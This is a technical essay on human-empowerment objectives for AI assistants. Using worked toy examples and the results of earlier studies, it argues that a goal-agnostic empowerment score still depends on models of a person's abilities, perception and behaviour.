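# Does maximising human empowerment avoid modelling human behaviour?

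## What empowerment measures and why it seemed to need no model of people

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a drive for robots and simulated organisms that have no particular task. Such an agent can still prefer situations in which its actions make a difference. Later researchers proposed that a machine built to help people should raise the empowerment of the person it is helping. The main attraction is that the machine would not have to know what the person wants. It is much less clear that the machine could do without any model of the person, although it can seem that way.

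Empowerment is appealing because an assistant, whether a robot or a chatbot, seldom knows what its user is trying to do. The standard approach is for the assistant to watch the person's actions, infer which goal would best explain them, and then help with that goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), point to two ways this goes wrong. The true goal may not be among those the assistant considers, or the person may not act the way the assistant's model of people predicts. The assistant can then work towards something the person doesn't want, which may be worse than no help. In their grid-world simulation, a helper that guessed wrong sometimes pushed a heavy block onto the square the simulated person was trying to reach. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may not know their own goals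 and that their preferences change.

To infer someone's goal from their actions, the assistant needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose actions that serve their goal, with some random error. This is a model of human behaviour, and the assistant needs it because it is inferring goals. If the assistant doesn't need to infer goals, it seems not to need the model either.

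### Buttons, lamps and bits

A *policy* gives the probability that an agent will take each action in each state. A *channel* gives the probability of each outcome following each action. The word "channel" comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it. Klyubin and colleagues treat an action as the signal sent and a later state of the world as the signal received.

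*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing the action tells one about the outcome, for a given way of choosing actions. With $A$ for the action and $S$ for the later state,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome is to someone who doesn't know the action, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. If the two are equal, the action made no difference to the outcome.

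Mutual information depends on the channel and also on the probabilities with which actions go into it, which information theorists call the *input distribution*. *Channel capacity* removes the second dependence by taking the best case: it is the largest mutual information obtainable over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introductory survey, write it for each current state $r$ of the world as

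$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S \mid r)$$

where $p(a)$ is the input distribution.

Suppose a person sits at a panel with four buttons, and each button lights its own lamp. Pressing the buttons equally often makes the four lamps equally likely, so $H(S)$ is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Each button always lights the same lamp, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero. The person's empowerment is 2 bits.

If the panel is rewired so that buttons three and four both light the third lamp, only three outcomes remain, and empowerment falls to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Pressing all four buttons equally often no longer achieves the maximum, because the third lamp would come on half the time and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. Pressing the first two buttons a third of the time each and the other two a sixth of the time each achieves it. If all four buttons light the same lamp, empowerment is 0 bits,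 and adding a fifth button for that lamp wouldn't increase it.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues show. Chance lowers empowerment. If every press lights one of the four lamps at random, the panel produces as much variety as the first one did, so $H(S)$ is again 2 bits. But knowing which button the person pressed doesn't help predict which lamp lights, so $H(S \mid A)$ is also 2 bits and empowerment is zero.

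The same calculation works over longer periods if one treats a whole sequence of actions as a single input. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. It has 25 two-step sequences, but these lead to only 13 different squares on open floor (about 3.7 bits) and 6 in a corner (about 2.6 bits). An agent that prefers higher empowerment will therefore move out of the corner without being told that corners are bad.

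Klyubin and colleagues stress that capacity depends on the channel alone, whereas mutual information also depends on how the sender chooses signals. The button panel therefore still has a capacity of 2 bits even if the person using it has pressed only the first button for ten years. The input distribution that achieves the maximum is only a step in the calculation, and even an agent maximising its own empowerment does not act on it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent that might like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because having that option raises the place's score, but that won't jump if the fall would break it.

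### From an agent's own control to someone else's

Klyubin and colleagues wanted to replace the utility functions that engineers design by hand for each task. They looked to nature for candidates, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. These have little in common on the surface, but more of each means more options. They also cite the board game Othello, where players got better once they understood mobility, the number of moves open to them. Capacity works more generally than a raw count of moves because it accounts for different actions having the same effect and the same action having different effects.

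This version of empowerment is deliberately self-contained. The channel runs from the agent's own actuators to its own sensors, and two outcomes count as different only if the agent can perceive the difference. Turning a page with the left hand or the right is the same action to someone who sees only the page, but two actions to someone who also feels their hands move. The survey by Salge and colleagues lists "local" among the aims of the measure, alongside "universal" and "task-independent". Local means that, ideally, the agent can compute its empowerment from information it can acquire itself. In follow-up work, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent that rebuilt a simulated block world to serve its own options, producing structures that depended on the body it was given.

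Researchers turned gradually to the empowerment of other people. Salge and Polani credit the core of the idea to another paper that Salge and colleagues published in 2014, and by 2016 Guckelsberger and colleagues had used similar measures to steer a computer-controlled companion that supports the player of a dungeon game. In their 2017 paper, Salge and Polani applied the idea to robots, partly because they wanted a formal stand-in for Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human. They defined human empowerment as the capacity from the human's actuators to the human's sensors, and had the robot choose actions that kept it high. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path, and the robot can safely block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and low when the robot crowds the person. When the robot is far away, its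 position doesn't affect the person's empowerment. The robot had no information about whether the person wanted to get past.

Du and colleagues made this a training objective. They add the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weighting coefficient, to whatever general reward the assistant already has, such as one for avoiding collisions. As far as they know, they were the first to use the idea successfully with real people. In their toy example, a robot operates four doors, A to D, for someone who wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal picks B by mistake, while one that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase empowerment, because the person can't fit through A and D leads to the same place as C.

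The formula for empowerment hardly changes between 2005 and 2020, but the position of whoever has to compute it changes a lot. Empowerment is a causal quantity. To fill in the table, one has to know what happens if the agent performs an action, which can differ from what tends to happen around the times when it does. Salge and colleagues warn in the survey that observed data will serve only if one can rule out a common cause of the action and the outcome. An agent can do this by experiment, trying its own actions in an arbitrary order and observing the outcomes.

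An assistant can't control the person's hands to test what each button does. It sees only the presses the person makes when they have a reason to. If the person presses button two only at dusk, when a timer also switches on the second lamp, watching won't reveal whether the button works. If the person never presses button four, watching provides no evidence about what it does. The assistant might know the wiring from some other source, or might assume that this person can do roughly what other people can. These may well be good assumptions, but they are about a person, and an agent measuring its own empowerment doesn't need them.

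### The argument from "no goals" to "no human model"

The reasoning that makes empowerment look free of any human model goes like this:

1. The objective contains no term for what the person wants.
2. Everything else it needs is a fact about the environment.
3. So an assistant can maximise it without assuming anything about the person.

Neither Du and colleagues nor Myers and colleagues put it that strongly. Du and colleagues write that their agents can learn to assist "Without any information or prior assumptions about the human's goals or intentions". They also say that the assistant doesn't know the person's policy, so they treat the person's movements as part of the rules by which the environment changes. But they don't disclaim knowledge of what the person can do, and in the grid world they state outright that the assistant assumes the person can move into any adjacent free square.

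Myers and colleagues claim that their method helps people "without requiring a model of the human's reward function" and, more broadly, "without assuming a human model". They say their only structural assumption is that the environment contains a notion of actions taken by the human. They contrast their method with those that treat human actions as the result of some optimisation, so "human model" probably means a model of that kind. Their method doesn't start from a fixed theory of why people act as they do, but it still depends on how the person behaves, because it measures influence under the policy the person actually follows (they call this effective empowerment) and requires access to the person's actions.

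Later work extends the claim about goals to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that neither assumes nor infers the user's goal. The assistant learns to fill in text as long as a language model assigns the continuation a high enough probability, and to leave the less predictable parts, where the real decisions are, to the person. This method uses no goal, but it does predict what would have come next anyway. When the text is the person's own, that is a prediction about the person's behaviour.

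There are three separate claims about what the empowerment objective can do without. The first is that it needs no goal model, meaning no assumptions about what the person wants. The second is that it needs no behaviour model, meaning no assumptions about which actions the person *will* take. The third is that it needs no ability model, meaning no assumptions about which actions the person *can* take and what those actions lead to.

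The claim about goals is correct, at least for the formula above, which has no symbol for a goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure of power built from goals, and describes goals as "completely absent" from empowerment. A designer still has to pick a time horizon and decide which outcomes count as different, and a bad choice can make the assistant unhelpful, but neither choice requires guessing what this particular person wants. Such an objective is usually called *goal-agnostic*.

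Being goal-agnostic doesn't settle the other two claims. Heitzig and Potham (2026) show this by construction in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their robot holds no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but they explicitly give it a model of how people would behave under different possible goals and a structural understanding of how the world responds. They criticise the older measure for ignoring bounded rationality, i.e. people's limited ability to find and carry out the best action, so they see leaving out a behaviour model as a defect rather than a useful simplification.

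The claim about behaviour has some merit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the maximising input distribution only to score a state and deny that it predicts the person's conduct, which is right on the definition alone. But Salge and colleagues state in their survey that the maximisation treats whoever chooses the actions as free to act and not bound to any strategy. This assumption is fairly harmless when an agent rates its own options. When an assistant uses the score as a proxy for how much influence an actual person has, it is an open question whether that person could or would choose actions in anything like the way the maximisation assumes.

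The second premise, that everything else is a fact about the environment, looks doubtful. People are part of the environment, and they still have to be described. Salge and Polani ran into this problem even when computing a robot's empowerment for the robot's own benefit. In their simulation, a safety device shuts the robot down whenever it gets too close to a human. They calculated the robot's empowerment at each position twice, changing only the assumed distribution of the human's next three steps, and the map of good and bad positions changed.

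The dependence is more direct for the person's own empowerment, because the person is one end of the channel. Salge and Polani say that the robot has to pick out the human in the scene and know the human's possible actions, how the human perceives the world, and what the human's actuators can do. They call this "not a trivial problem" and suggest that strongly simplified models may be good enough. They may be right, but a simplified model of a person's perception and abilities is still an ability model. In the toy scenario, door A is useless only because of the person's size, and a robot that had measured the doors but not the person would have counted it as a way out.

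## What the assistant must know about a person's actions and their effects

Du and colleagues give no numbers for the four-door example, and two of the paper's four conference reviewers found the drawing hard to follow, but the example is small enough to work out in full. Suppose the person makes one move, either staying where they are or walking through any door that is open and wide enough for them. Door A is too narrow, B leads to one place, and C and D both lead to another. With all four doors open, the person can end up in three places, counting where they started, so their empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. An assistant that has the person's width wrong and treats A as passable counts four places and computes 2 bits.

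| Open doors | Places the person can end up | Real empowerment | What the mistaken assistant computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A and C | 2 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| B and C | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| B, C and D | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| All four | 3 | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |

The assistant's reward includes the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight. Even with B and C already open, the mistaken assistant will therefore open A whenever 0.42 times the weight exceeds the penalty for opening a door. The person doesn't gain the 0.42 bits of empowerment that the assistant predicts.

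That mistake does fairly little harm, because B and C are open anyway. It becomes more serious if the assistant can open only two doors. The assistant then computes 1.58 bits for every pair except C and D, and three of those five pairs include A. If it picks one of the three, the person has one way out instead of two. The opposite error also does harm, because an assistant that wrongly thinks B is too narrow will leave it shut if opening doors carries any penalty.

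None of these numbers can be calculated until someone has specified which actions the person has, what each one leads to, how far ahead to look, which outcomes count as different, whether the person can react to what they see along the way, and what the assistant will do in the meantime. Researchers often describe these as part of the agent's situation. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, write that the dynamics of the coupling between agent and environment fully specify empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a capability of the whole system, given a time horizon, a convention about resolution and an energy use, rather than as a score for any particular way of behaving. Both descriptions are accurate, but the coupling depends on the agent as well as the environment, so when the agent is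 a person, much of the specification describes that person.

### Which actions, and what they lead to

Jung and colleagues compute three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up a passenger and drop one off. Central squares generally score higher than corners, but the score also rises on and around the square where a passenger is waiting, because the pick-up action only has an effect there. If the calculation left out that action, the square would lose its advantage. An assistant that didn't know the driver could take passengers would compute no benefit from clearing the road to a waiting passenger.

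An assistant could also credit a person with actions that aren't theirs. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a toy case in which an external schedule sets the next state and the agent's own actions do nothing. The agent's empowerment is zero, but the calculation returns 1 bit if the modeller mistakes the schedule for the agent's choice. An assistant could make the same mistake in a house where a timer controls the lights, and would then try to protect an influence over them that the resident doesn't have.

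Even when the assistant has the right list of actions, their effects can depend on who performs them. Tsiokos simulates an agent that moves left or right around a ring and sometimes slips. Raising the agent's skill, which has three levels, makes slips rarer and changes nothing else. Median empowerment over two steps rises from 0.73 bits at the lowest level to 1.00 at the middle level and 1.34 at the highest. Some increase is expected because less noise normally means more capacity, and the simulated worlds are very small. Still, the empowerment of two users with identical controls can differ by almost a factor of two, and an assistant that knows only their controls will give both the same score.

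Salge and Polani assume that the agent has somehow acquired an accurate enough model of what its actions lead to. The agents in Jung and colleagues' experiments learn such a model by trying actions and observing the results. An assistant that needs a model of someone else's actions can't learn it this way.

### How far ahead to look, and what counts as different

Du and colleagues treat the time horizon as a number for the designer to set. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, instead measure influence on the state at a random future time. The probability of picking the state $t$ steps ahead is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which falls gradually as $t$ increases. The discount factor $\gamma$ therefore fixes the timescale. The chosen state is nine steps ahead on average when $\gamma = 0.9$, and ninety-nine steps ahead when $\gamma = 0.99$.

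The number of steps the assistant looks ahead can change whether one situation scores higher than another. Tsiokos compares two versions of the ring world that differ in one respect. In one version, how far a left or right move carries the agent depends on a phase that shifts from step to step, so the order of moves matters. Median empowerment over a single step is 1.05 bits in both versions. Over two steps, it is 1.66 bits where order matters and 1.12 bits where it doesn't. An assistant that looks one step ahead would score the two worlds equally, even though they differ by about half a bit for someone who can carry out two moves in a row.

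The person takes those steps, so what falls within the horizon depends on how fast they move. In ten seconds, a brisk walker can reach the next room, but someone with a walking frame perhaps cannot. The number of action sequences also grows very fast with the horizon. With the taxi's six actions, there are 216 sequences of three steps and about 60 million of ten, and the capacity calculation counts each as something the driver could do.

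Deciding which outcomes count as different raises a similar problem. If positions are real numbers and nothing is random, two different movements will usually end in at least slightly different positions. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment is then at its maximum everywhere, so it can't be used to distinguish good situations from bad ones. They fix this by adding a little random noise, which they interpret as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also adds noise to keep the capacity finite, and uses a matrix called a sensor to select the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control.

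An engineer can look up the precision of a robot's motors and cameras. To help a person, the assistant needs the corresponding numbers for their hands and eyes. Suppose each of the four buttons from the earlier example lit the same lamp in a different colour. Someone who can't tell the lamp's red from its green has 1.58 bits of influence over what they see, but an assistant that assumes normal colour vision computes 2 bits.

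Limited eyesight is one reason to leave a distinction out of the description of the outcome. Another is that the distinction doesn't matter to the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a robot can free either a board of seven switches, which have no bearing on anything the person might want, or the paths to four possible goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the paths about 3.7. Leaving the switches out of the description would reverse the ranking, because a person whose paths were blocked could then affect nothing included in it. A designer can leave them out without knowing which goal this person has, but needs some idea of what people in such a place might care about.

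### Reacting along the way

Suppose a shuttle drops a person at random at either the north or the south entrance of a building. From the north entrance, the library is on the left and the café is on the right. From the south entrance, they are reversed. If the person must choose left or right before boarding, they have no influence over where they end up, because either turn leads to the library half the time. If they can look around on arrival before turning, they can always reach whichever one they choose, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment.

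Engineers call a plan fixed in advance *open-loop* and one that responds to events *closed-loop*. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions of empowerment. The original 2005 definition is open-loop because the input to the channel is a sequence of actions chosen without regard to what happens along the way. Capdepuy proposed a closed-loop version in 2011. Du and colleagues use the open-loop form. Ji and colleagues instead use what they call skills as the input. Each skill is a rule for reacting to whatever state comes up, such as "head for the library".

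Once people can react, ordinary mutual information is no longer a safe measure of influence. Imagine someone who watches a lamp that flashes red or green at random and presses a matching button each time. Their presses and the flashes carry a great deal of information about each other, but the influence runs entirely from the lamp to the person. Capdepuy's version therefore uses *directed information*, which counts only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next observation by someone who has already seen the earlier ones:

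$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Here $A_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ actions and $O_i$ is the $i$-th observation. For the person copying the lamp, every term is zero. Abel and colleagues explain that the total mutual information is exactly the sum of this quantity and the influence of observations on actions.

In the form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, since a person who can react to events can also ignore them. The two are equal if nothing happens by chance, because there is then nothing unexpected to react to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call their closed-loop form the most generous of the available measures. It also assumes complete perception and memory, in that the person sees the full state at every step and each action may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

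A first-time visitor to the building can see which entrance they are at but doesn't know where the library is from there, so they are effectively in the same position as someone who chose before boarding. A sign at each entrance would raise their influence from 0 bits to 1. But an assistant that uses the open-loop form computes 0 bits with or without the sign, and one that assumes a fully informed person computes 1 bit with or without it, so neither would have a reason to put up the sign. To detect the sign's benefit, an assistant needs a model of what the visitor knows.

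### The assistant and the person in each other's world

Someone going through a door depends on the assistant having opened it. Salge and Polani accordingly treat the robot as part of the person's environment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write down how it gets into the channel:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

The right-hand side averages the probability of the next state $s'$, given the human's action $a_h$ and the robot's action $a_r$, over the robot's policy $\pi_r$. Suppose there is a single door, and each time the person tries it, the robot opens it with probability 1/2. Staying put always works, but heading for the door gets the person through only half the time, so their empowerment is about 0.32 bits instead of the 1 bit they would have if the door always opened.

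So an assistant can't score the person's situation without forecasting its own conduct, which is what it is trying to choose. The score also depends on what the person understands. If the robot opens doors on request, then asking is an action with an effect, but it adds to a person's options only if they know that the robot will respond.

Other people's behaviour also affects the channel. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the formula for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several agents that interact. Salge and Polani show how a default assumption about another agent's behaviour can matter. In the dungeon game, the human player could shoot an arrow that would kill the computer-controlled companion. The companion's model of the world treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, so the companion always avoided the line of fire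 and tended to keep away from the player. The developers then changed the model so that the player would never choose an action that killed the companion, and the companion became less inclined to flee. The example concerns the companion's own empowerment, but what looked like a model of the game included an assumption about human behaviour.

Du and colleagues do something similar when they count the person's movements among the rules of the environment. They write the next state of the person and the assistant as a function of the current state and the assistant's action alone. If $\pi_h$ is the person's policy and $T$ gives the response of the world to both of their actions, folding the person in amounts to this:

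$$P(s' \mid s, a_a) = \sum_{a_h} \pi_h(a_h \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_h, a_a)$$

where $a_a$ is the assistant's action. An assistant that learns $P$ from experience learns this average without ever separating the two factors. Suppose it trains in a flat whose tenant always leaves by door C. It will find that opening B is never followed by anyone going through B. When a new tenant moves in who prefers B, the assistant will carry on predicting the old tenant's movements. Nobody wrote a behaviour model, and yet the assistant has one.

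The folded function also can't be used to compute the person's empowerment, because summing over the person's actions removes the channel's input. The assistant needs a separate account of what the person could do. Du and colleagues say the assistant observes the person's actions and states when they share a workspace, and receives them directly when they share the controls. Their assistant therefore relies on both an average of what people did during training and a list of what this person can do, and the method doesn't ensure that the two are consistent.

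In Du and colleagues' study with real users, participants steered a simulated lunar lander together with a software copilot. To save time, the researchers first trained each copilot for 500 episodes with a simulated pilot that repeated its previous action 85% of the time, then for 50 episodes with the participant. The copilot's algorithm learns the values of actions and doesn't build a table of transitions, but it learns those values from the same experience a table would be built from, and most of that experience came from the simulated pilot. A reviewer of the paper asked whether 50 episodes were enough for the copilot to learn anything from the human. The same reviewer noted that the assistant's actions can change how people behave, which would make the average it has learned out of date.

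### The gridworld test

The doors example was an illustration. Du and colleagues ran their comparison with goal inference in a small simulated grid. A simulated person moves greedily towards a goal square, among blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent free square. It sees the blocks and the person but not the goal, and it assumes that the person can step into any free square next to them. To estimate the person's empowerment, it samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

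The competing assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it every time the person moves. Du and colleagues tested it with two candidates that included the true goal, with two that didn't, and with every square as a candidate. They also tested an oracle that is given the goal, and a stand-in for empowerment that needs less computation and measures how widely the final states vary. The person started either in a corner, shut in by two blocks, or in the centre, shut in by four. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial counted as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

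| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Cheaper stand-in for empowerment | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
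| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

For the large set of candidate goals, Du and colleagues report the same figures whether the goal was "known" or "unknown", which makes sense if the set contains every square. When there were two candidates and one was right, goal inference never failed and was faster than empowerment. Otherwise, it failed about half the time from the centre. Empowerment never failed from either starting position, but from the centre the person needed two and a half times as many steps as with the oracle. The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for goal inference come only from the half that succeeded and overstate its speed.

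For such a small world, this 2020 result is fairly convincing about mistaken assumptions about a person's goals, but it provides no evidence about mistaken assumptions about their abilities, because the assistant was right about which steps the simulated person could take. If the person could move only left and right, the assistant would still give the same score to clearing the square above them as to clearing the one on their left, even though clearing the square above would leave them just as stuck. Du and colleagues didn't run a case like this, so their table doesn't show how quickly the 100% would fall.

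The person's behaviour also affected the result, although it wasn't part of the score. A gap between the blocks leads to success only if the person walks through it, and this person always headed straight for the goal. A reviewer of the paper remarked that in both of its test environments, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. The end states that the assistant counted also included the positions of the blocks. The person couldn't move the blocks, so any variety in those positions would have come from the assistant.

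### Is ability easier to observe than desire?

A defender of empowerment can accept all this and reply that abilities are still easier to observe than desires. A person's goal is hidden and may change within minutes, but someone can measure the person's width with a tape, and it stays the same when the person decides to go to the café instead of the library.

The reply works well for a joystick or a keyboard. The lunar lander study had six possible inputs, each a combination of thruster settings. The copilot received every input directly, and the simulated craft responds to an input in the same way whoever gives it. The ability model is then little more than a list of the controls. But such a list omits reaction speed, which limits how often a slow player can use each of the six inputs. Du and colleagues describe the game as extremely difficult for most people, partly because it demands fast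 reactions.

The reply is weaker when a person's options depend on more than the controls. An assistant can observe a skill only when someone attempts the task, and skill changes with practice. Knowledge is even harder to assess. A keyboard shortcut works on every copy of a program, but it is hardly an option for a user who has never heard of it. Fatigue can make an action that was available in the morning unavailable by evening. Physical facts about a person and a building don't show what that person is socially permitted to do. A junior employee is physically able to walk into the director's office or message the entire company, and an assistant that counts these as options will overestimate the employee's freedom.

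An assistant that infers a person's abilities from their ordinary behaviour must also guess their goals, which the empowerment objective was supposed to make unnecessary. If the person never presses button four, they may be unable to reach it, or they may not want the fourth lamp on. The missing presses are evidence of inability only if the person had a reason to press the button, which is an assumption about what they want.

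The assistant can ask what a person can do, invite them to try things, or assume they are like most people, all without guessing at their goals. Asking works for permission and partly for knowledge, though people can't list the shortcuts they don't know. Typical values are good enough for many purposes. They are least reliable in elder care and prosthetics, which Du and colleagues suggest as applications, because those users' abilities differ from the average and may have changed within a year. The reply is right about interfaces and physical measurements, but it doesn't hold as a general rule.

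### Actions the person can afford

Fatigue, money and time have at least one convenient feature: they can enter the calculation as costs. Tsiokos gives each action $a$ a cost $c(a)$ and each starting state $s_0$ a budget $r(s_0)$. A sequence of $H$ actions is feasible if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(a_t) \le r(s_0)$$

and *feasible empowerment* is the capacity of the channel with all other sequences removed. Suppose door B is five paces away, door C is two, and the person can manage three. By the ordinary measure, opening either door alone gives the person 1 bit. By the restricted measure, opening C gives 1 bit and opening B gives nothing, so an assistant that can open only one door has a reason to choose C.

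*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* also makes energy use part of the definition, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* caps the total power of an agent's actions when it computes capacity. These restrictions make empowerment more realistic for an assistant, because an option that would exhaust the person no longer counts as much as an easy one.

Tsiokos's version is deliberately simple. It checks the total cost against the budget at the start and ignores what happens on the way, so it rules out a walk the person could finish after a rest on a bench. Tsiokos acknowledges that the result can be too high or too low when budgets refill or costs depend on how events turn out. The measure also keeps the open-loop form, in which the person can't change plans halfway through.

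The costs and the budget are also part of the ability model. In the ring world, the agent's remaining budget is part of the state, so the calculation uses its exact value. An assistant doesn't have an exact value for how far a particular person can walk this afternoon, and if it assumes a limit of six paces when the true limit is three, it will again score door B at 1 bit.

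## Treating human actions as freely chosen inputs

To compute mutual information, an assistant needs a probability for each of a person's actions, as well as a list of those actions and their effects. Empowerment treats each action as an input that someone could set at will, and doesn't base these probabilities on how often the person actually takes each action. The reasons for doing this come from research on causation and on robots, and they apply less well to a person than to a robot.

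### Setting the action instead of watching it

Suppose again that a timer switches on the second lamp at dusk. Button two doesn't work, but the person presses it every day at dusk and never at noon, and an assistant checks the panel at those two times. In the assistant's records, the lamp is on whenever the person pressed the button and off whenever they didn't, so the mutual information between presses and light is 1 bit. If a coin toss decided each time whether the person pressed the button, the lamp would be on half the time with or without a press, and the mutual information would be zero.

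The coin toss is an *intervention* in the sense of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that imposing a value means going into the system and setting the variable, whatever it would otherwise have been. Write $\hat a$ for an action that someone has set in this way and $z$ for the time of day, and assume that nothing else affects both the press and the lamp. The probabilities from watching and from intervening are then

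$$p(s \mid a) = \sum_z p(z \mid a)\, p(s \mid a, z), \qquad p(s \mid \hat a) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(s \mid a, z)$$

The formulas differ only in that the left-hand one contains $p(z \mid a)$, the probability that it is dusk given that the person pressed the button, while the right-hand one contains $p(z)$, the share of the checks that fall at dusk. The term $p(z \mid a)$ describes the person's habits, and it made a dead button look as if it worked. But the right-hand formula also depends on what happens after a press at noon, and the person has never pressed the button then. The assistant won't find out what a noon press does, however long it watches, unless the person changes their routine.

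Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, used interventions to define a measure of causal strength called *information flow*. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives their definition. In the simplest case, an experimenter picks actions at random, with the same probabilities they would have without the intervention, and computes the mutual information between action and outcome. Salge and colleagues use the same channel from actions to outcomes, but with the action probabilities that maximise the mutual information.

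Calculating empowerment therefore removes the person's behaviour in two steps. Intervening removes the link between the person's actions and circumstances, and maximising removes the effect of how often the person takes each action. Someone who always presses button one on the working four-button panel has an information flow of 0 bits but an empowerment of 2 bits.

Watching people act would be enough to learn the effects of their actions if nothing affected both the action and the outcome. But people look at the world before they act, and what they see may also affect what happens next. Someone who takes an umbrella when the sky is dark will usually walk on wet streets, but taking the umbrella doesn't make the streets wet.

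*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that Ay and Polani's measure removes confounding by ignoring everything upstream of the variable that the experimenter sets. Intervening on a person's action removes the influence of what they see, remember, want and fear, which is roughly what a behaviour model describes. It preserves the action's effects, which are roughly what an ability model describes. This is a good argument that one can define the score without a behaviour model, but it doesn't explain how an assistant that can't intervene on a person would learn those effects.

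A more basic objection to measuring influence this way is that an intervention disturbs the system, and according to *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) it remains unclear how far the result describes the undisturbed system. This hardly matters for a lamp, because the wiring responds in the same way no matter why someone presses the switch. But other people do respond to reasons and to frequency. Suppose an employee complains once a year and the manager always acts on it, partly because the complaints are so rare. Treating "complain" and "stay silent" as two inputs with two reliable outcomes gives 1 bit a day, but to achieve that rate the employee would have to complain on half of all days, and the manager would soon stop listening. The calculation correctly implies that the employee could complain today and get a result, but it overstates what they could do every day, because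 it holds the manager's response fixed while varying the employee's conduct.

### Why the maximum and not equal probabilities

Jung and colleagues give a practical reason for maximising. They study an agent's body and its connection to the world without specifying the controller that decides what the body does. Without a controller, there is no default action distribution, so the modeller must supply one. Jung and colleagues consider two natural candidates: the uniform distribution, which makes all actions equally likely, and the distribution that maximises mutual information.

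They argue that the uniform distribution can understate a real choice when many actions have the same effect. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Making them equally likely gives about 0.08 bits, close to the 0 bits of an agent with no influence. The maximising distribution puts half the probability on the last action and splits the other half among the other 99, which gives 1 bit, the correct figure for someone who can choose between two outcomes.

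The problem grows with the time horizon. Jung and colleagues describe a small world with two actions and a dead-end state. From the state next to it, the agent can enter the dead end or stay out. Maximising over the probabilities of action sequences gives two effective outcomes at every horizon. If all action sequences are equally likely, the effective number falls from 2 over one step to 1.75 over two steps and 1.14 over five. These figures fit a world where only one of the 32 five-step sequences avoids the dead end, so an agent acting at random would almost certainly enter it within five steps.

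Many human actions only work if people perform the right sequence. Suppose a back door has a keypad, and only one of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes opens it. If all codes are equally likely, typing a code carries about 0.0015 bits of influence over whether the door opens, compared with 1 bit under the maximising distribution. A resident who knows the code has the full 1 bit, but a uniform calculation would give the assistant almost no reason to repair the lock. A visitor who doesn't know the code is in much the same position as someone typing at random. Maximising therefore assumes that the person can pick out the sequence that works, even though it makes no prediction about how often anyone uses the door.

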